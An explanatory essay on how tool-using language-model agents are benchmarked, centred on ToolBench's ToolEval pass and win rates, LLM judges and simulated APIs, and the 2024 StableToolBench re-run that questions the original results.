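# Evaluating tool-using language-model agents with simulated APIs and pairwise win rates

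## Tool calls, solution paths and why they are hard to grade

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling software tools and reading their responses before it answers. On its own, a language model only produces text, and its knowledge ends with its training data. Tools let it look up a train time, search a company's records or send an email. Many of these tools are web services. The agent reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a request to a service and receive a response.

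Researchers measure how well an agent uses its tools with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of requests with a method for scoring what the agent does with each. Good benchmarks are hard to build because the services behind the tools keep changing and most requests have more than one good solution. Benchmark designers have responded by simulating the services and having a second language model compare the agents' attempts, but both methods introduce new problems.

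### How an agent works through a request

The agent has to work out from documentation what each API is for and how to call it. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) gathered thousands of public APIs into a benchmark called ToolBench. For each API, they recorded a name, a description, the required and optional parameters, sample code and an example response.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* illustrates a tool call with a weather tool. The tool's definition consists of a name, a one-line description and two arguments, a location and a unit of temperature. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a call with Paris as the location. The developer's application runs the tool's code and gets back a short structured record that gives the temperature as 25 and the unit as C. The application then sends the model the whole exchange so far, and the model either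 answers the user or makes another call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request. Other software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation. When a developer supplies the tool, the model receives its description and the result but never the implementation. The backend, meaning whatever produces the response, may be a live service, a store of past responses, a program or another language model. If the response is well-formed and plausible, the agent cannot directly tell which of these produced it.

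Qin and colleagues write the loop down compactly. At round $t$ the model $M$ produces an action $a_t$ from the user's instruction and everything that has happened up to then:

$$a_t = M(\text{instruction}, a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_1$ is the response to action $a_1$, and so on. Each action contains a "thought" in ordinary language, the name of an API and the parameters for the call. An attempt ends with a call to one of two special functions, one for submitting a final answer and one for giving up. A solution path is the full record of the attempt, from the first thought and call to the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory".

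### ReAct and depth-first search

An agent that follows one line of thoughts and calls to its end is using ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). Earlier work had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately, while ReAct interleaves them. The paper expands the agent's set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language, so a thought also counts as an action. A thought only adds to the text from which the model produces its next step, for instance by splitting the request into parts or revising the plan after an error. It does not change the outside world or bring back a response.

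In chain-of-thought prompting (CoT), a model reasons in text without calling any tools. Yao and colleagues built their CoT comparison by deleting the actions and responses from their ReAct examples. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), one of the main benchmarks and a successor to ToolBench with stored and simulated responses, reports ReAct scores under the label "CoT". The agents in its single-line "CoT" runs do call tools, and the figures it lists as ToolBench's published CoT results are the ones that Qin and colleagues had published under the name ReAct.

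Qin and colleagues saw two weaknesses in ReAct. After an early mistake, the agent can keep making the same faulty call, and it explores only one direction. Their alternative is a "depth-first search-based decision tree" (DFSDT), in which each step is a node. The agent follows one branch and calls the give-up function if it concludes that the branch won't lead to a solution. The search then opens a new branch from an earlier node, where the prompt includes a list of what the agent has already tried and an instruction to do something different. Qin and colleagues preferred depth-first search because it can stop at the first valid path, whereas exploring many branches side by side would have required far more model calls.

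A classical search would generate several candidate steps at each node and rank them, but ranking $n$ candidates in pairs takes on the order of $n \log n$ model calls. Qin and colleagues noticed that the candidate generated first usually ranked highest anyway, so they dropped the ranking. As a result, an agent that never abandons a branch under DFSDT does just what it would have done under ReAct. An agent that does abandon one gets another chance and makes more calls, so a gap between a ReAct score and a DFS score partly reflects the extra calls.

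### Two attempts at one request

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lyon and for three museums open there.

In Path A, the agent makes two calls. The first goes to a forecast API, which returns rain and 12 degrees. The second goes to a museum directory, which returns an error. The agent then stops calling tools, gives the user the forecast and reports that the museum search failed.

Path B has four calls. The first two calls and their responses are the same as in Path A. The third goes to a different directory, which returns a list of museums, and the fourth looks up their opening hours. The agent gives the user the forecast and the names of two museums, one fewer than the user wanted.

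Both paths could come from a ReAct agent, since an agent can try another tool without abandoning its line.

An answer key for scoring these paths goes out of date because the correct answers change. A request for tomorrow's forecast has a different answer each day, and a museum that is open on Saturday may be closed on Monday. The tools change as well. Guo and colleagues found that some APIs in ToolBench's collection had disappeared, rejected the benchmark's credentials or changed their parameters. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes real tool environments as evolving independently of the agent's actions.

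This also makes comparisons between agents unfair. Suppose the museum directory was down only on the morning of Path A. A second agent making the same two calls that afternoon would have got the museum results and scored higher, though it did nothing better. Qin and colleagues therefore insist that models under comparison use the same version of the APIs.

Even if the services were frozen, the grader would still have no model solution. An agent could look for museums before checking the weather, consult one directory or three, or fetch the whole week's forecast and pick out a day. Qin and colleagues regard the number of potential paths for an instruction as infinite, and they cite this and the changing APIs as their reasons for not annotating a reference path for each test. Anthropic reports that, in its own testing, checks requiring particular tool calls in a particular order proved too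 rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

For the Lyon request I would not expect that advice to settle much.

Both answers are incomplete. A strict pass-or-fail rule would fail both, while a lenient one might pass Path B because it names two museums, or Path A because it openly reports the error. A grader can tell whether Path B's museums came from the directory or from the model's memory of Lyon only by reading the path. Qin and colleagues were surprised to find that human experts often disagreed about which of two paths was better. One expert might prefer a path that reaches the answer in a few calls, while another might prefer a path that tries every API to cross-check the information.

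### Replacing the backend and comparing the paths

Because live services change, designers replace the live backend. The simplest substitute is a cache, a store of earlier calls and their responses, which returns the same Lyon forecast every time an agent makes the same call. A cache has no response for a call that no one has made before. Designers can fill that gap with a program or with a simulator, a language model that writes the response an API might have given. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents against a simulator, cites the cost and privacy risks of live APIs as well as their instability. Guo and colleagues argue that a simulator asked about today's weather need only supply a reasonable temperature, not the real one. That is defensible if the aim is to see whether the agent picks the right tool, fills in the arguments and reads the response properly, but the agent's answer can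 then be faithful to the response and still be wrong about Lyon. A simulator that always supplied a list of museums would also remove the error at which Paths A and B diverge.

Because a task can have many acceptable solution paths, designers use a judge, a language model that grades one path or chooses between two. The judge works from written criteria, so it can accept a path that no one foresaw. Qin and colleagues give their judge the instruction and two solution paths and ask which is better. If one path always comes from the same fixed agent, the baseline, then the other agent's win rate is the share of tasks on which the judge prefers its path, given a rule for ties. This comparison avoids having to decide whether two museums out of three is a pass. The experts' disagreement remains, since the judge must still weigh a short, frank path against a longer and more useful one. Anthropic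 lists pairwise comparison among its model-based graders and warns that such graders give varying results and need calibration against human graders. When the backend is simulated, the simulator might also make up one of Path B's museums, and the judge would find little reason in the record to doubt it.

### Tools that read and tools that change things

Every call in the Lyon example only reads data. If the user had also wanted tickets, the agent would have needed a tool that changes the museum's booking records. These records are an example of state, the data behind a tool that calls can read or change. OpenAI's guide mentions one tool that looks up account details and another that issues refunds. A single tool can both read and change data, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a database with one API for reading and another for writing.

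The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, includes optional labels that developers can use to declare a tool read-only, or to declare its changes destructive rather than additive. These labels are only hints, because a server can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Under the standard, applications should therefore distrust labels from servers they do not already trust.

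Tools that change state make a backend much harder to replace. After an agent books two tickets, the next call that lists the user's bookings must return them. A cache that repeats an earlier response would return the old list, and a simulator that receives only the current call would have no record of the purchase. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark that simulates personal applications, describes a related difficulty: a simulator with sound logic may still fail because it lacks an entity that exists in the real environment, such as a user ID. State changes also cause problems for DFS, because abandoning a branch returns the agent to an earlier point in its attempt but does not cancel the tickets on a live service.

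In return, state gives a grader something firmer to check. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls this final-state evaluation. The designers specify a target state with a reference sequence of calls, and an agent solves the task if it leaves the data in an equivalent state, by whatever route. The check is pass or fail and doesn't require a judge's opinion, but it ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction. It also cannot distinguish Path A from Path B, because neither changes any data, so a grader has only the answers and the paths to go on.

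## ToolBench and ToolEval: the first win rates over solution paths

Qin and colleagues released ToolBench in the summer of 2023. They ran agents on live web services and had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-16k) grade the attempts. Their grading program, ToolEval, produces a pass rate and a win rate, and StableToolBench later adapted both. The models in these experiments are now several generations old.

### Building the tasks

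Qin and colleagues took their APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers publish web services. A tool there often bundles several APIs, so a weather tool might have one for current conditions and another for forecasts. They started with 10,853 tools and 53,190 APIs, called each API, and dropped those that did not work, responded slowly or returned unusable output such as error messages. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs. Of the earlier collections they list, API-Bank had real responses but only 53 APIs, while APIBench had 1,645 APIs but no real responses.

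Qin and colleagues then used ChatGPT to write the requests. They sampled a few APIs at a time, showed it the documentation and three example requests by human experts, and asked for ten requests that those APIs could meet. Each request had to be at least thirty words long and need two to five APIs, preferably without naming them. In one example from the prompt, a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for its birth, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel near downtown Houston.

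Few real users would ask for that combination. A more serious problem for grading is that the prompt told ChatGPT to make up whatever details the APIs required, such as IP addresses, street names and coordinates. Some of these details will match nothing in a service's data, so no agent can complete those requests, however well it uses the tools.

ToolBench has three kinds of request. I1 requests need the APIs of a single tool. I2 requests combine tools from one of RapidAPI's 49 categories, such as sports or finance. I3 requests combine tools from one of its "collections", narrower groupings that can cut across categories. For I2 and I3, Qin and colleagues picked two to five tools from the same category or collection, because tools picked at random from the whole marketplace rarely fit into one natural request. ChatGPT produced 87,413 usable requests for I1, 84,815 for I2 and 25,251 for I3.

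Qin and colleagues also used the collection to train their own agent, ToolLLaMA. They had ChatGPT search for solution paths with DFSDT, then trained one of Meta's open LLaMA models on those paths. The six test groups measure how well ToolLLaMA generalizes beyond its training data. In I1-Inst., I2-Inst. and I3-Inst., the requests are new but the tools appeared in training. In I1-Tool, the tools are new but come from categories that appeared in training. In I1-Cat. and I2-Cat., the categories are new too. These distinctions matter little for the other agents, which had no such training.

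The project's README, in a copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 200 test requests per group. In the main tests, each agent receives the APIs from which ChatGPT wrote the request, so it does not have to search through all 16,464. If an API's response exceeds 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), the software removes fields that ChatGPT had marked as unimportant, then cuts off whatever still exceeds the limit. In the Lyon example, this could remove the third museum from a long directory before the agent sees it.

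### When an attempt passes

A fixed answer key wouldn't work because the services change and a task can have endless solution paths, and human grading would have been slow. Qin and colleagues instead followed AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluator in which a language model compares two models' answers to the same prompt. ToolEval compares whole solution paths, including the tool calls.

ToolEval's first pass rate was crude because it didn't check whether the answer was right. An agent passed if it ended by calling the final-answer function within 200 actions, unless simple rules detected an apology such as "I'm sorry, based on the existing APIs, I cannot give a proper response". The README announces a new and "more stable" ToolEval on 29 September 2023, and the results that later work cites come from that version.

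In the revised version, the judge considers whether the request is solvable, meaning that at least one of the supplied tools could help with it. A request is unsolvable if, for instance, none of the tools is relevant or the request contains invalid details, such as a bad email address.

For a solvable request, an answer that completely resolves it passes. An incomplete answer or a refusal fails if the tools returned valid information. But if the agent tried all the APIs and none returned anything useful, it passes even if it answers incompletely, refuses, or gives up. An agent that gives up after only a few calls fails. The judge may label a path "unsure" if the answer doesn't make clear whether the agent resolved the request.

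For an unsolvable request, the agent passes if it gives up, refuses, or resolves the request anyway. It fails if it invents an answer and reports success.

Counting a justified refusal as a pass is reasonable on live services, because an agent can choose the right tools, fill in every argument correctly and still get only error messages. But the pass rate then no longer measures how often users got what they wanted. Two agents could both pass 60% of tasks while one answered far more requests than the other. An outage can even make a task easier, since the agent needs only to try every service and report that none worked. The scores therefore depend on the condition of the services on the day of the test, and in 2024 Guo and colleagues could not reproduce them.

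Under these rules, both Lyon paths should fail. The request is solvable, the forecast API returned valid information, and neither answer contains three museums. Path A cannot pass as a justified refusal because one of its two calls worked and it never tried the second directory. A lenient judge might still pass Path B for finding two museums.

### Choosing between two paths

To calculate the win rate, ToolEval compares each agent's path with one from the baseline, ChatGPT using ReAct. If the judge has passed one path and failed the other, the passing path wins. If both passed or both failed, the judge compares them directly and returns a win, a loss or a tie.

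Qin and colleagues give the judge six criteria for these comparisons. The last column shows which Lyon path each criterion favours, assuming both failed.

| Criterion | What counts as better | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Information richness | A final answer with more of the information the user needs | Path B |
| Factuality | A more accurate account of what the agent did and what failed | Path A, slightly |
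| Reasoning | A more detailed reason for any failure | Path A |
| Milestones | More intermediate goals reached | Path B |
| Exploration | More potentially useful APIs tried | Path B |
| Cost | Fewer repeated calls, if both paths used the same number of APIs | Does not apply |

Path A wins on factuality and reasoning because it reports that the museum search failed, while Path B gives two museums without explaining the missing third. Path B would probably win overall, but the criteria have no set weights, so a judge that gave candour the most weight could choose Path A and still follow the rules.

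Exploration is the most debatable of the six criteria. Suppose Path B's second museum directory had also returned an error, and the agent had then given the same answer as Path A. The user would have waited longer for no benefit, but Path B would win on exploration because it tried one more API. Such persistence has some value when services are unreliable, but rewarding it also favours agents that call many tools. The cost criterion cannot correct for this because it applies only when both paths use the same number of APIs.

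ToolEval's first version had the opposite preference when both paths solved the request. The judge was to choose the path with fewer steps and consider the quality of the answer only if the steps were equal. More successful calls and a wider variety of tools counted in a path's favour only when both paths had failed. Within a few months, Qin and colleagues went from rewarding the shorter of two successful paths to rewarding the one that tried more APIs, and they called both measures "win rate". Each rule matches the preferences of some of the human experts they consulted.

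### From votes to a win rate

A language model can return different verdicts on the same input, so ToolEval collects at least four verdicts from its judge on each item and takes the majority, both for passes and for comparisons. The commands in the README set this number to seven. They also show that the user must compute pass results for both agents before running the comparison program, which reads those results.

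Voting removes some of the noise. Suppose the judge chooses the better of two paths 70% of the time, independently on each vote and with no ties. The majority of seven votes is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{7-k} \approx 0.87$$

Now suppose an irrelevant feature of the worse path biases the judge, so that it chooses the better path only 40% of the time. By the same formula, the majority of seven votes is right with probability of about 0.29, so voting makes the verdict more consistent but less accurate than a single vote.

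The position of a path in the prompt could be such a feature, since judges can favour whichever candidate comes first or second. The README does not specify the order in which the judge sees the two paths, or whether the program shuffles them between votes. Without shuffling, any positional preference would favour the same path in every vote.

The last step is to count the verdicts. If $w$ is the percentage of tasks that an agent wins and $t$ the percentage that it ties, its published win rate is

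$$W = w + \frac{t}{2}$$

ChatGPT with DFS won 56.9% of its comparisons, tied 14.7% and lost 28.4%. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of about 64.3%. Qin and colleagues split the ties this way to make the main table easier to read, and they give the original wins and ties separately. With ties split, an agent above 50% won more often than it lost.

### The 2023 results

The README that Ecosyste.ms copied gives these averages. Each is the unweighted mean across the six test groups. ChatGPT with ReAct has no win rate because it is the baseline.

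| Method | Model | Pass rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Claude-2 | 6.8 | 34.4 |
| ReAct | Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5 | 33.2 |
| ReAct | ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| ReAct | ChatGPT | 40.2 | – |
| ReAct | GPT-4 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| DFS | Claude-2 | 22.6 | 43.5 |
| DFS | Text-Davinci-003 | 43.1 | 46.3 |
| DFS | ChatGPT | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| DFS | ToolLLaMA | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| DFS | GPT-4 | 71.1 | 70.4 |

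DFS helped every model. It brought ChatGPT level with GPT-4 using ReAct on win rate, and above it on pass rate. Some of this gain comes from making more attempts. Qin and colleagues measured how much in an earlier experiment with ChatGPT on 3,000 requests, using the first, cruder pass rule. A single ReAct run passed 29.3% of requests on average. Repeating ReAct until it had used the same budget as DFS, and counting a pass if any run succeeded, raised the figure to 39.9%. DFS reached 48.8%. Matching the budgets therefore closed more than half of the gap between ReAct and DFS. The remaining nine points are better evidence that it helps to return to an earlier step and try something different.

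With DFS, ToolLLaMA passed slightly more tasks than ChatGPT, the model that had produced its training paths, but had a lower win rate. ToolLLaMA did a little better, with a pass rate of 67.3% and a win rate of 63.1%, when a search program chose its APIs from the whole collection instead of the set assigned to each request. Qin and colleagues had seen a similar effect in some groups in their first experiments. They concluded that the collection had better substitutes for many of the APIs in the assigned sets.

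ChatGPT with ReAct had similar average pass rates under the two versions of ToolEval, 44.0% in an early README for *ToolBench* and 40.2% later, but its results for different types of task changed considerably. In the early results, it passed between 56% and 66% of tasks in the single-tool groups and only 22% to 28% in the I2 groups. In the later results, it passed between 41.5% and 46.5% in all five of these groups. The new pass rules may explain much of this change, but the test sets had also doubled from 100 requests to 200 and the services may have changed, so the published numbers are not enough to separate the causes.

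Pass rate and win rate rank the agents differently. Text-Davinci-003 with ReAct passed more than twice as many tasks as Claude-2 with ReAct, yet had a lower win rate. With DFS, Text-Davinci-003 passed more tasks than the baseline but lost to it more often than it won. Such reversals can be legitimate, since the win rate is supposed to measure the quality of a path as well as its success. But Claude-2's win rate mostly reflects the quality of failed attempts.

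### Wins between two failures

Claude-2 with ReAct passed 6.8% of tasks, but it won 30.7% of its comparisons even before ToolEval added half of the ties. Under the stated rules, a path that failed cannot beat one that passed, so Claude-2 could win only when it passed the task or when both it and the baseline failed. Wins on tasks it passed could account for at most 6.8 of the 30.7 points.

In general, let $p$ be the agent's pass rate, $w$ its wins before ties, and $f$ its wins in pairs where both paths failed, all as percentages of tasks. Then

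$$f \geq w - p$$

For Claude-2, this gives at least $30.7 - 6.8 = 23.9$ points. If Qin and colleagues applied their rules to the same runs, more than three-quarters of Claude-2's wins came from pairs where neither agent passed the task.

The baseline, ChatGPT with ReAct, passed 40.2% of tasks. If every path that did not pass counts as a failure, both agents failed on at most 59.8% of tasks. Claude-2 must then have won between 40% and about 51% of the pairs in which both failed, so the judge rated its failures nearly as good as ChatGPT's, or slightly better. Claude-2's published win rate of 34.4% reflects both this rough parity and the fact that it completed far fewer tasks.

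The same subtraction works for published win rates, because a failed path cannot tie with a passing one. Pairs of failures account for at least 18.0 of the 47.0 points for ToolLLaMA with ReAct, at least 20.9 of 43.5 for Claude-2 with DFS, and at least 7.2 of 64.4 for GPT-4 with ReAct. The weakest agents can gain the most points this way because they fail most often.

There is a case for counting wins between failed paths. Path B in the Lyon example fails the task but still gives the user a forecast and two museums, which is more useful than a forecast alone. A metric that gave every failure the same score would lose that difference. But the total win rate combines wins between two successes with wins between two failures. One agent wins 34% of the time but completes fewer than 7% of its tasks, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from the win rate. ToolEval already has the labels needed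 to report wins separately for pairs of passes, pairs of failures and mixed pairs, which would solve this problem.

Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models trained for conversation, did not pass a single task, and Qin and colleagues give both of them zero wins and zero ties. But the baseline also failed well over half of the tasks, and under the stated rules those pairs should have gone to the judge, which could have returned a win or a tie. Perhaps the two models' paths were so poor that the judge preferred the baseline every time, or perhaps Qin and colleagues entered the zeros without running the comparisons. The first version of the paper left the two models' win rates blank. The paper does not explain why these two models received no credit for their failures when Claude-2 did.

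### Agreement with human annotators

To check the judge, Qin and colleagues had people grade the paths that four agents produced for 300 test requests. The annotators decided whether paths passed for ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4, all using DFS. They picked winners only between ChatGPT with ReAct and ChatGPT with DFS. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 87.1% of the time on passing and 80.3% of the time on winning.

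Some of this agreement would arise even if an annotator gave the same answer every time. In the main results, the three DFS agents passed about two-thirds of their tasks, so an annotator who passed everything would have matched the judge on about two-thirds of similar paths. ToolEval preferred ChatGPT's DFS path 56.9% of the time, so an annotator who always chose DFS would have matched it on more than half of the pairs. The judge does clearly better than these baselines on both measures, but 80.3% agreement is less impressive than it would be if the baseline were zero.

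The 80.3% agreement on wins also combines pairs decided by a rule with pairs compared by the judge. ChatGPT's pass rate was 24.6 points higher with DFS than with ReAct, so in at least 24.6% of pairs one path passed and the other failed, and the winner was decided by rule. Those are likely to be the easiest pairs for people to agree on. If so, agreement on the pairs that reached the judge was below 80.3%.

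Both paths in every human-checked comparison came from ChatGPT, so the experiment did not test how the judge compares paths by different models, or whether ChatGPT as the judge rated ToolLLaMA's paths too highly. ToolLLaMA had been trained on ChatGPT's paths. The experiment also did not include an agent that fails nearly all the time, such as Claude-2 with ReAct, whose win rate depends almost entirely on how the judge compares failures.

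An earlier check suggests how well any judge could do. For ToolEval's first version, Qin and colleagues collected four human judgments on each of 600 pairs of paths, this time including GPT-4 with ReAct. The early ToolBench README reports that the annotators agreed with one another 83.54% of the time and with the judge 80.21% of the time, so by that measure the judge was only about three points worse than another person. Qin and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts varied slightly less than people's when they repeated the same comparison, though this consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

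The later README gives no comparable figure for agreement among people under the revised criteria, but Qin and colleagues describe agreement among the experts in their initial investigations as relatively low. When two experts prefer different paths because one values speed and the other values cross-checking, a judge that follows the exploration criterion will pick the second expert's path. That verdict reflects the benchmark designers' choice of criteria, so collecting more votes from the judge will not show that the first expert is wrong.

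## The 2024 re-run of ToolBench: what had changed

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce some of ToolBench's published pass rates. They took the 200 single-tool requests in the I1-Inst. group and kept the original settings, including the later version of ToolEval. Their agents were ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) and ToolLLaMA, each with ReAct and with DFS. All four pass rates were lower than those Qin and colleagues had reported.

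| Agent | Method | Published (%) | Re-run (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ReAct | 41.5 | 35.2 | −6.3 |
| ChatGPT | DFS | 54.5 | 53.2 | −1.3 |
| ToolLLaMA | ReAct | 25.0 | 15.0 | −10.0 |
| ToolLLaMA | DFS | 57.0 | 34.0 | −23.0 |

Guo and colleagues report the first change as a fall of 32.5%, but going from 41.5 to 35.2 is a fall of about 15%. A fall of 32.5% would have left 28.0. The percentage is probably the mistake, because ChatGPT scored between 31.5% and 37.5% in three more ReAct runs on the same requests.

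Those extra runs also show how much the pass rate varies when nothing is changed. The three ReAct scores were up to 6 points apart, and three DFS scores were up to 8.5 points apart. Given this variation, ChatGPT's drops of 6.3 and 1.3 points are too small to establish that anything had changed since 2023.

ToolLLaMA's losses are harder to attribute to chance, and something specific to ToolLLaMA probably accounts for much of the difference between its losses and ChatGPT's. Guo and colleagues attribute ToolBench's instability to unstable services and an unreliable judge, but both agents called the same collection of services and had the same judge. If dead services had caused ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop with DFS, ChatGPT with DFS should have dropped by more than 1.3 points.

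In September 2024, Guo and colleagues announced in the StableToolBench README that they had found problems in the code that ran ToolLLaMA, which could well explain its lower scores in the reproduction. With the code corrected, its StableToolBench pass rate on this group rose from 32.3% to 51.8% with ReAct and from 44.5% to 61.0% with DFS. The corrected DFS score is about level with ChatGPT's 60.3%, much as the two agents had been level in 2023. These scores come from a different backend and a different judge, and the README does not specify whether the faulty code also ran the reproduction. Still, the corrections raised ToolLLaMA's scores by about as much as they had fallen in the reproduction, so the fall from 57.0 to 34.0 is weak evidence that ToolBench's services had decayed. Guo and colleagues' project page lists ToolLLaMA's uncorrected scores, which matters for anyone comparing agents.

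### How many services had gone

Guo and colleagues also tested all 16,464 APIs in the collection directly. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the calls, sent them with a ToolBench access key, and sorted the responses by keyword. Only 44.4% of the APIs answered successfully, while 49.2% were unavailable and 6.4% refused authorisation. Qin and colleagues had kept only APIs that worked when they built the collection in 2023, so more than half appear to have failed within a year.

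The breakdown of the 8,095 unavailable APIs changes that picture.

| Outcome | APIs | Share of all APIs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4 |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8 |
| Could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7 |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4 |
| Parameter change | 591 | 3.6 |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5 |
| Other | 248 | 1.5 |

Guo and colleagues trace the parsing errors to mistakes in how the local copy of the API documentation had been processed, and they fixed them for StableToolBench. A call that failed this way doesn't show whether the service behind it was running. Excluding the parsing errors, 3,848 APIs were unavailable. That is 23% of the collection if all the services behind the parsing errors were working, or 31% if those services failed as often as the rest.

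It is also unclear whether the parsing errors were new. If the documentation was already faulty in 2023, the same calls would have failed in the original experiments, so the errors could not explain a decline. Faults that appeared later could explain one, but the remedy would then be to repair the files rather than replace the services.

Not all of the 3,848 APIs had shut down. "Could not connect" includes timeouts and rate limits, which may last only minutes. A "parameter change" might mean that a developer had altered the API or that GPT-4 Turbo had written a bad call. "Not found", with 583 APIs, is the clearest sign that a service no longer exists, but it also includes internal errors.

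Sorting by keyword can also mislabel both working and broken APIs. The published rules count any response containing the word "connection" as a connection failure, which could include a working flight search that lists connecting flights. They count any response without an error message or a matching keyword as a success, so a museum directory that returned an empty list for every city would be classed as working.

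The survey therefore supports a weaker claim than its headline, namely that a substantial minority of the services had stopped answering ToolBench's calls, at least temporarily, and that the results of a benchmark that depends on them will change over time. How much this affected the re-run is unknown, because Guo and colleagues surveyed the whole collection and give no separate figure for the APIs that the 200 test requests needed.

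### Which tasks the judge called solvable

ChatGPT with DFS kept almost all of its pass rate, which is odd if many services had failed. Repeated runs by Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation. On 4 February 2024, they ran ChatGPT three times with ReAct and three times with DFS on the same 200 requests, and recorded how ToolEval's judge, GPT-3.5, labelled the tasks and the answers.

| Run | Tasks called solvable | Tasks called unsolvable | Answers called solved | Pass rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
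|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct 1 | 168 | 23 | 19 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| ReAct 2 | 165 | 29 | 16 | 31.5 | 46.5 |
| ReAct 3 | 151 | 40 | 20 | 37.5 | 53.0 |
| DFS 1 | 116 | 68 | 17 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| DFS 2 | 122 | 59 | 20 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| DFS 3 | 132 | 54 | 22 | 55.0 | 56.0 |

The judge labelled the remaining tasks "unsure". The win rates are measured against the first ReAct run, so that run's 50.0 is only a reference point.

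Whether a task is solvable depends on the request and the tools, which were identical in all six runs. Yet the judge called 151 to 168 tasks solvable when it graded ReAct and only 116 to 132 when it graded DFS. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference looks systematic rather than random. Guo and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps the longer DFS records, with more failed calls in them, made the requests look impossible, but that could only have happened if the judge saw the records when it assessed the tasks.

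Under Qin and colleagues' written rules for ToolEval, an agent fails an unsolvable task if it invents an answer. But as Guo and colleagues describe the calculation, any answer to an unsolvable task counts as a pass. An agent can therefore gain a pass if the judge relabels a task from solvable to unsolvable, even if the agent's answer is no better.

On average, DFS passed 50.7% of tasks and ReAct 34.0%, a gap of 16.7 points. The judge labelled 30.2% of tasks unsolvable for DFS and 15.3% for ReAct, a gap of 14.8 points before rounding. Nearly nine-tenths of DFS's advantage in these runs therefore came from tasks that passed because the judge labelled them unsolvable. The methods produced almost the same number of solved answers, 16 to 20 for ReAct and 17 to 22 for DFS. By the judge's labels, ChatGPT solved only about one request in ten with either method, while its pass rate was between 31.5%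 and 55%.

That share is approximate because the labels do not fully explain the pass rates. ToolEval settles many of the unsure cases at random. Even if every random decision had favored the agent, the first ReAct run could have passed at most 62 tasks: 23 unsolvable tasks, 9 unsure tasks, 19 solved answers and 11 unsure answers. But its pass rate of 33.0% corresponds to 66 tasks. The judge votes several times on each item, so the pass rates and the labels may combine those votes differently.

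DFS does have some effect. When Guo and colleagues fixed the set of solvable tasks in advance and switched to a stronger judge, ChatGPT with DFS still led ReAct by about eight points on this group. But the 13-point lead for the same group in the 2023 results could include some of the same inflation, and Qin and colleagues did not publish the task labels needed to measure how much.

Guo and colleagues also tested the judge directly, by having three people label a sample of its decisions. The judge, GPT-3.5, was right about whether a task was solvable 65% of the time and about whether an answer solved the task 68% of the time. When choosing between two paths, it was right 56% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance with only 50 pairs. That is far below the 80.3% agreement on wins that Qin and colleagues found, but their check included pairs that ToolEval settles by rule. The gap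 is easier to explain if the 50 pairs were ones that the judge had to compare itself.

### ChatGPT against its own earlier run

The repeated runs also test the win rate. ReAct 2 and ReAct 3 are the same agent as the baseline, so their true win rate is 50%. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points, so an agent exactly as good as the baseline would usually score between 43% and 57%. ReAct 2 scored 46.5% and ReAct 3 scored 53.0%, both well inside that range.

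All three DFS scores, 54.0%, 48.0% and 56.0%, are close enough to 50% that sampling error alone could have produced any of them, including the one in which DFS lost to ReAct. Their average, 52.7%, still does not clearly separate DFS from the baseline. Qin and colleagues had published a win rate of 60.5% for the same agent, method and group. That is about three standard errors above 50%, so their result was unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a single re-run of this size could easily have failed to confirm even a real advantage of a few points.

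Guo and colleagues point out that the win rates do not follow the pass rates. This is stranger than it first appears, because an agent's automatic wins over failed paths exceed its automatic losses by exactly the difference between the two pass rates. If $p$ is the agent's pass rate, $p_0$ is the baseline's and ties count as half a win, then

$$W = 50 + \frac{p - p_0}{2} + J$$

where $J$ is the net effect of the pairs that the judge compares directly. If those pairs split evenly, $J$ is zero.

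The first DFS run passed 50.5% of tasks and the ReAct baseline passed 33.0%. If the judge had split the pairs it compared evenly, DFS would have had a win rate of 58.75%, but it had 54.0%. On the same assumption, the other two DFS runs would have had win rates of 56.75% and 61.0%, but they had 48.0% and 56.0%. If the program used the printed pass rates, the judge preferred the ReAct path more often than the DFS path among the pairs it compared in all three runs. DFS led the baseline in two runs only because of its automatic wins, and many of those must have depended on the label "unsolvable".

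This shows how an error in the pass labels carries over into the win rate, where readers can't detect it from the final percentage. Given the judge's accuracy on comparisons, we can't conclude from this that the DFS paths were worse.

### Disabling tools that still worked

To isolate the effect of failing services, Guo and colleagues randomly disabled 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools whose APIs had worked in their survey. Whenever an agent called a disabled tool, it received an error message that the API had not returned any useful information. There was no replacement backend. The agents worked through the I1-Inst. requests as before, and Guo and colleagues scored each set of attempts three times and averaged the results.

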